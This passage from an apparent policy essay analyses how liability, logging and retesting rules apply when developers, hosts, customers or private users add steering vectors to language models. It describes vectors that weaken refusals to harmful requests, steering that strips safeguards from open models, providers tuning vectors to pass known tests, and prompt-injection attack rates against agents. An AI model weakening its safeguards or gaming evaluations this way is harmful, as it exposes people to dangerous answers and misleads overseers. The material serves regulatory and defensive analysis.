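**A hosting company adds the vector to an open model.** If the change is substantial, the host is liable in the EU as the manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product the modification did not affect. That would be difficult, because a steering vector changes the input to every later layer. Even if the change isn't substantial, a host that sells the service under its own name counts as a manufacturer. A host that is only a distributor is liable if no responsible party in the EU can be found and the host doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

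The original developer may be liable too, if it released the model commercially. It would argue that the model was safe at release and the host's changes were outside the developer's control. The man could answer that the developer's licence expressly permits modifications, and that control includes authorising them. The preamble excludes cases where a manufacturer merely makes it technically possible to add a component or doesn't prohibit it, but a licence goes further. A court might still hesitate to hold the developer responsible for a vector the developer had never seen.

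In New York, the developer could argue that whoever added the steering vector altered the product, much like someone who cuts a hole in a machine's safety gate. That defence would be weaker in states that stress foreseeability, since it is well known that people steer open models.

**A customer sets the vector through the developer's API.** Say a home-repair company sets a vector to shorten the answers in its own app, which the man consults. The company is the manufacturer of the app, and the developer supplied the model as a component. In the EU, both are liable if the model was defective, and the man can claim the full amount from either. The developer has a defence available to component makers if it can prove that the defect came from the app's design or from instructions the company gave to the developer. That defence would be more convincing if the company had uploaded its own vector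 than if it had picked one from the developer's menu.

If the man had chosen the setting himself, a court could reduce his compensation if he had been careless, for example by ignoring a clear notice that short answers might omit safety warnings. In the US, the developer would struggle to defend itself by calling the change an unexpected alteration, because the developer offered the setting. In Lopez v. Precision Papers (1986), New York's courts made an exception to the alteration defence for products that the maker designed for use without a safety feature.

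| Who adds the vector | Who is liable in the EU | What the man must prove in the EU | The developer's alteration defence in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer, and any company that built the model into its product | Defect, injury and the link between them | Not available |
| Hosting company | The host, if the change is substantial or it sells under its own name; perhaps the developer | The same, and facts that make the host a manufacturer | Strong in New York, weaker where courts stress foreseeability |
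| Customer, through the developer's feature | The customer, if it sells the product under its own name, and usually the developer | The same, for the app and for the model | Weak, because the developer offered the feature |

### Proof without a record

The man's conversation shows what the model answered, but not which vector was active. If he repeats the question a month later, the company may have removed the vector, and the model may give the warning. The developer could then present its safety tests of the unsteered model as evidence that the product was safe and dismiss the answer he received as a rare accident. If a host modified the model, the man might not even know that it did.

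The directive gives claimants some help with this. Once the man has shown his claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in a form he can understand. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees a vector. If the defendant refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

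But a company only has to disclose evidence it has. If it never recorded its steering, it may have nothing to disclose, and the court may have no refusal to punish it for. A company with poor records could therefore do better in court than one whose records showed that a dangerous vector was active. The directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so if the man sued only the host, he might be unable to get the developer's records.

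Courts can presume a defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. Courts can also presume a defect after an "obvious malfunction", such as a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An answer that told the man to mix the two products might qualify. A missing warning is less clear, and a summary that omitted one drug allergy from a long medical record might look like an ordinary error.

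### What a duty to log configurations would change

A law could require companies to record the configuration behind each answer: the version of the weights, the steering vector, the layers it was applied to, its strength, and whether any switching condition was met. The man's lawyer could then request the record for his conversation. According to the preamble, courts should presume a defect if a product lacks the means to log its operation as the law requires. If the law required logging, a company that failed to build it in would have to prove that its product was safe.

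That presumption might not apply to a company that kept logs and then deleted them, so the duty should include a retention period. From December 2027, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, including events that help identify a substantial modification, and providers must keep the logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't mention steering settings, and its logging requirement doesn't cover ordinary chatbots. Six months is also shorter than the time limits for claims. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and can usually sue up to ten years after the product went on the market.

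Keeping such logs for ten years would be affordable. If each entry took 100 bytes, a service with a billion requests a day would produce 100 gigabytes of logs a day, or 36.5 terabytes a year, which fits on a few hard drives. The log could identify each vector by a code, and the company would store each vector only once. The log could omit the conversation, which the claimant often already has, so the risk to other users' privacy would be small. A company could still falsify its own logs unless attestation protected them.

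A log doesn't prove that a vector caused the harm, but it lets an expert test this. The expert can ask the same question hundreds of times with the vector and hundreds of times without it, then calculate

share due to the vector = (rate with vector − rate without) / rate with vector

If the steered model omitted the chlorine warning in 30 per cent of its answers and the unsteered model in 3 per cent, steering would account for (30 − 3) / 30, or 90 per cent, of the steered model's omissions. This assumes that the vector never restores a warning the model would otherwise have omitted. The man doesn't need this figure to sue a developer for its own steering, but it would help him respond if the developer cited its safety tests. It would also help a court divide the cost between a developer and a host.

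The result could sometimes favour the company that added the vector. By the same calculation, Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector accounts for about 95 per cent of the steered Llama 3's answers to plain harmful requests, but only about 22 per cent of its answers to disguised ones, because the unsteered model already answered most of those.

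## The same steering changes under each rule, and the arguments over where to draw the line

The safety rules often differ on whether the same steering vector requires anyone to test the model first. Liability law determines who pays if the steered model hurts someone.

### Five changes under five sets of rules

Consider five uses of steering:

- **JSON format.** A developer adds the JSON vector to every request its hosted model receives.
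- **Hidden limit.** A developer secretly weakens the model's answers on one subject whenever a classifier flags a request.
- **Emergency refusals.** After a serious incident, a developer adds a vector that makes the model refuse more.
- **Persona.** A customer uses the developer's API to choose a vector that gives its chatbot a cheerful personality.
- **Private use.** Someone steers an open model on her own computer, for herself.

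For the first four, the table assumes that the model is part of a recruitment tool (under the EU's high-risk rules) or a device that summarises patient records (under the FDA's). The last column applies the car rules by analogy.

| Change | EU, models | EU, high-risk systems | US state laws | FDA | Car rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON format | No new model, because the developer is changing its own | New assessment if unplanned and it affects, say, accuracy | New report only if the developer's framework counts the change as substantial | New submission if it could significantly affect the summaries | A record of the update; no disclosure as a conditional device, because it is always on |
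| Hidden limit | No new model, but the assessment at launch should cover any systemic risk | New assessment if rankings get worse, though the tool's provider may not know | Probably no new report, because it adds no catastrophic risk | New submission likely if it weakens clinical answers | Disclosure, with a reason for weakening the model |
| Emergency refusals | No new model | New assessment if unplanned and the tool can no longer handle some applications properly | New report only if the framework counts it | New submission likely, unless it only restores the cleared standard | A record, and a return to the authority if it affects the approval |
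| Persona | No new model, because it takes far too little compute | New assessment if it affects compliance; the customer may become the provider | No duty on the customer, who did not train the model | The customer judges the risk, as the device's manufacturer | A record for each setting the developer offers |
| Private use | No duty, because she puts nothing on the market | The same | No duty, because she did not train the model | No duty, because she sells no device | No duty, because the rules bind manufacturers |

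The entries in the high-risk column depend on a change's effects. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists changes that require a new assessment, including unplanned updates that materially alter a system's accuracy or robustness. A steering vector that changed how a recruitment tool ranked applicants would fit that description.

### When compute and effect give opposite answers

The JSON vector is the clearest example of the disagreement. If a hosting company added it to someone else's model, the compute would fall far short of the EU's threshold, so the change would not count under a test based on compute. It would count under a test based on effect, because Xiong and colleagues found that the same kind of vector weakened Llama 2's refusals.

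The compute test can also count a model as new when there is little new to evaluate. Suppose a company trains a model further on a cleaner copy of the same data, using 40 per cent as much compute as the original training, and the model's abilities and refusals barely change.

A test based on whether the weights changed can treat equivalent changes differently. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of a small Qwen model by editing its weights directly, without training. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that this edit, which many commentators saw as a new kind of programming, was equivalent to steering in a fixed direction. The strength of the steering depends linearly on the current activations.

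This goes further than writing a constant vector into the bias. Let z again be the intermediate list that a layer multiplies by its weights W, and let a second list s set the steering strength, so that the strength is s · z. Then

Wz + (s · z)v = (W + vsᵀ)z

where vsᵀ is the table of numbers made by multiplying every number in v by every number in s. If v = (2, 1), s = (0.5, 0) and z = (4, 3), both sides add (4, 2) to Wz. Some steering that varies with the text can therefore go into the weights as well. Steering that switches on at a threshold can't, because a matrix multiplication has no switch.

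### Leaving steering out of the definition of a model change

The Joint Research Centre's study classifies steering as a technique that does not directly modify a model. This makes the rule easy to enforce and lets companies know in advance which changes count.

The result from Wang and colleagues is awkward for this position, since the same change in behaviour would count if someone edited the weights but not if they steered the model. A defender could consistently reply that such a small edit shouldn't count either, but this would also exempt vectors as harmful as the compliance vector of Xiong and colleagues.

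A better reply is that a rule can require a developer to test a system without counting the model inside it as new. The AI Act already does this for high-risk systems, but most chatbots aren't high-risk, so a hosting company that steers one usually wouldn't have to test it.

### Steering compared with system prompts

A system prompt can also change a model's behaviour a great deal, and developers often edit prompts without repeating their safety tests. If that is acceptable, it seems unfair to require new tests for steering.

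Recent comparisons support the first part of this objection. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) tested both methods on open models. One test scored the model from 0 to 2 on working a given concept into a fluent and relevant answer. Another scored it from 0 to 100 on showing a trait such as sycophancy, with the steered text held to the same coherence as the prompted text.

| Test and model | Simple averaged vector | Instruction in the prompt | Best new steering method |
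|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, Gemma 2 2B | 0.178 | 0.731 | 0.871 |
| Concepts, Gemma 2 9B | 0.322 | 1.075 | 1.120 |
| Traits, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| Traits, Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.8 | 71.6 | 83.9 |

The best method acts at every layer and calculates a separate strength for each token. On formatting instructions, prompting beat every steering method in two of four models, and combining prompting with steering worked best in all four. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) also describes prompting as a strong baseline that can offer a better balance between control and text quality.

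Prompting and steering also have something in common inside the model. Heyman and Vandeputte treat a prompt as a form of steering that the model carries out itself. They measured how far an instruction moves the activations at each token, and found that prompts move some a long way and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering moves them all equally. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* derived a vector from text by averaging the effects of 30 suffixes that had steered Gemma 2 2B towards German. The vector reproduced the behaviour in 67 or 80 per cent of cases, depending on the strength.

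*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It proves that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. There are only countably many prompts, but activations vary continuously, so nearly all possible activations correspond to no prompt. Even if someone designs a steering vector to match a prompt's activations at one token, the two sets of activations diverge at the next.

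This proof alone can't justify extra tests. It concerns exact matches between activations, and two different sets of activations can lead to the same answer. It also relies on an earlier result that two different prompts almost never produce identical activations, so almost every new question puts a model into a state that no tester has seen, with or without steering.

A more useful difference between a prompt and a steering vector is that a reviewer can read the prompt. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that the amount of retesting should depend on the stakes, how opaque the change is, and how broad a claim the developer makes about the system. A vector is more opaque than a prompt asking for short answers, so it needs more testing when the stakes are the same.

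Some prompts need testing too. Philipp Hacker, a lawyer at the European University Viadrina, and Matthias Holweg, a professor at Oxford's business school, discuss system prompts in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, published online in December 2025. They consider changes to these prompts generally insubstantial, but make exceptions for prompts that create a major risk, such as an instruction to produce hate speech. The comparison with prompts therefore supports extending an effect-based rule to risky prompts rather than exempting vectors.

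### Retesting after any large change in behaviour

An effect-based rule would require a new evaluation whenever behaviour changes by more than a set amount. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes one with three levels. If a change shifts the model's abilities or refusals beyond a threshold, or gives it a new dangerous ability, the provider must fully re-evaluate the model. If the model's answers drift in other ways, the provider updates the documentation. If the provider changes a component such as a prompt or classifier, it logs and discloses the change within a fixed period.

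The proposal does not mention steering vectors, but the JSON vector could trigger all three duties. It is a new component, and it is meant to change the format of answers, which Abraham and Bucknall give as an example of drift. If it also weakened refusals enough, the provider would have to re-evaluate the model.

As under the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems, a provider might have to test a change to learn whether the duty applies. A small screening test could solve this. Suppose the unsteered model answers 2 per cent of harmful requests and the regulator wants to detect a rise to 5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the provider needs to send each version about 590 requests. Under attack, the unsteered model might already answer 40 per cent, and detecting a rise to 45 per cent takes about 1,530 requests per version.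 The provider can run either test automatically and do a full evaluation only if the model fails.

Providers could still tune their vectors to pass a known test. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but accept that neither would remove the problem.

Hacker and Holweg keep the EU's one-third compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured review of who could be harmed and how. A modification would count as substantial if it crosses the threshold or the review finds a major risk. Companies that make substantial changes would evaluate the risks before release. For minor changes, they would write an internal analysis and keep records, without testing the model first.

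This would work well for dangers that people can foresee, such as connecting a model to documents on nuclear safety. But it would miss many harmful vectors, because reviewers would have little reason to expect a JSON vector to weaken refusals. Hacker and Holweg recognise a similar problem with fine-tuning and reject the assumption that a small dataset is harmless. They do not discuss steering, and write that a substantial modification generally involves changing the weights or biases.

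Their proposal for joint testing suits steering better. The original provider tests the base model and publishes the results. The company that modifies the model repeats those tests, looks for differences, and also tests the modified model in its intended use. If a fault appears only in the modified version, the modifier is normally responsible. They also propose a voluntary repository of original models, so that an investigator can later check whether the base model had the same fault. For a steered model, the shared tests would have to include attack prompts.

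Other proposals also vary how much re-evaluation a change requires. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, treats every change as a new claim that needs its own evidence, but doesn't require developers to rerun every test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, recommends targeted tests after minor changes and a renewed evaluation after changes to core behaviour. It also warns against releasing an update merely because it raises the average score. That warning applies to steering too, because a vector can improve the average answer while making rare ones more dangerous.

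### Approving routine changes in advance

Under a third approach, a developer describes its routine steering changes and the tests for each one in advance, as medical device manufacturers can do in the FDA's change plans. The developer can then make any listed change as soon as that change passes its tests.

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) uses a procedure of this kind to make a vector that protects AI agents from prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in a web page or document for instructions. The developer keeps the vector only if it passes tests fixed in advance, which check that it causes the intended change and that the model keeps its abilities. The program then subtracts the vector from every token that comes from a tool, such as a search engine. Across five open models with 8 to 106 billion weights, attacks succeeded in 21 to 100 per cent of cases without the vector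 and 0 to 17 per cent with it. The models kept 93 to 100 per cent of their performance on harmless tasks, though they lost more when they had to reason about the steered text.

Approving a range in advance works only if the vector behaves predictably within it. Hewitt's four-task vector shows that a developer can't take this for granted. Ordinary vectors vary too. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) examined 50 behaviours and found that different kinds respond differently as steering strength rises, so the safe range for one kind of vector is a poor guide to the safe range for another.

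A regulator can avoid much of this problem by approving only tested vectors, strengths and combinations, as in the plan for the clinical text assistant. This is close to Hewitt's own advice to expect complicated effects from any intervention and concentrate on strong evaluations. But the approach only covers changes that a developer can list. If a customer uploaded a new persona vector, the plan would not cover it until somebody had tested it.

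The choice of tests also matters. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests sorting changes into three risk levels before testing them, and forbids developers from reinterpreting the results afterwards. Its low-impact example is a change of wording, and its high-impact examples include changes to safety controls. A steering vector that shortens answers looks like a change of wording but could weaken a safety control. A developer could reasonably set stricter pass marks for changes it expects to be riskier, but it should test refusals at every level.

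### The cost of delaying a safety fix

A rule meant to prevent harm could also delay a vector that reduces it. Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Always Refuse*, steered a model with 8 billion weights towards refusal and reduced the success of attacks by about 40 per cent. Suppose a service receives 1,000 misuse attempts a day and answers 200 of them. A similar improvement would prevent 80 harmful answers a day, so delaying the vector for a two-week review would let through 1,120 that it could have prevented.

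On the other hand, the vector might be faulty. Let q be the chance of a fault, b the number of harmful answers a day that a good vector prevents, and d the number that a faulty one adds. On average, immediate release does less harm than waiting if

q < b / (b + d)

If a faulty vector would add 240 harmful answers a day, the developer should release it immediately only if the chance of a fault is below 80 / (80 + 240), or 25 per cent. This calculation leaves out useful answers that the model wrongly refuses to give. Such refusals could be serious too, for instance if a vector added after a poisoning also stopped the model from giving first aid advice.

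*When benchmark inferences do not compose* warns that letting a high-stakes system cause harm in order to learn whether it is safe only shifts the burden of uncertainty. This is a strong argument against releasing a new product early, but it is weaker in an emergency, because the unsteered model is already causing harm while the developer waits.

A rule could allow immediate release after a short automatic test, followed by a full evaluation within a few days. If the developer missed the deadline, it would have to remove the vector. Developers could also prepare and test a few refusal vectors before anything goes wrong. Either way, the exception should apply only to vectors the developer discloses, because companies might otherwise use it to hide limits on rivals' work.

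Under Hacker and Holweg's proposal, an emergency vector might need no new evaluation. They would treat a change as insubstantial if it reduces several kinds of risk and increases only one, as long as the reduced risks matter most for the system's purpose. This rule avoids delay, but a developer that hasn't tested the vector may not know how many risks it increases.

### Would disclosure and logs be enough?

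The least demanding proposal would let developers steer freely if they told people and kept records. Disclosure takes less work than testing, needs no threshold, and helps injured people find evidence. In June, public attention made Anthropic abandon its hidden safeguard within two days.

Current practice falls well short of this. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine gave their models version names, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes to existing models in their release notes. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the safety report. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. One researcher scored the companies from public information, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

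The hosting company Replicate offers better identification. It labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents and lets customers keep using old versions. Like a signature or a hardware measurement, such a code would reveal a new steering vector only if the vector were part of the data used to calculate it.

But even when people know that a developer has added a vector, someone still has to test it to find out what it does, and six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. That would make disclosure much more useful, especially if developers also let testers switch the vector off for comparison.

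Even then, the public would use the steered model before the testers had finished. This may be acceptable for a cheerful persona, but if a vector weakens refusals of requests about weapons, someone seeking that information might discover the weakness before the testers do.

### Customers, hosts and private users

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) consider who should be responsible when one party changes another's model. Their definition of such changes covers fine-tuning, software built around a model and "other techniques", so it would include steering. Governments could regulate the modifiers, require the original developers to limit the risks, or rely on liability law and voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues expect rules for original developers to be necessary, and would add direct duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk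 to an unacceptable level.

Each approach has a weakness. Modifiers are numerous and may know too little about the model to find the risks, while the original developer can't predict every modification and might ban useful ones to be safe. When a customer chooses a persona vector from a menu, the developer has the access needed to test each option, and the customer knows how its product will use the vector. If the customer uploads its own vector, the developer can run the shared tests before activating it.

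Anyone with a copy of a model's open weights can use steering to weaken its safeguards. A duty to test would be hard to enforce against private users, because a regulator wouldn't know who had a copy or what they had done with it. Abraham and Bucknall's proposal depends on a provider that controls the deployment, so they leave open models to future work.

A rule could require the developer, before it releases the weights, to measure how well the safeguards survive a sample of steering vectors and to consider the result when deciding whether to publish, because it can't recall the model afterwards. A rule could also cover a company that offers the steered model to the public. Such a company has customers and an address, so regulators could find it. It can also compare its version directly with the published weights, which would make joint testing easier for it than for a company that modifies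 a closed model.
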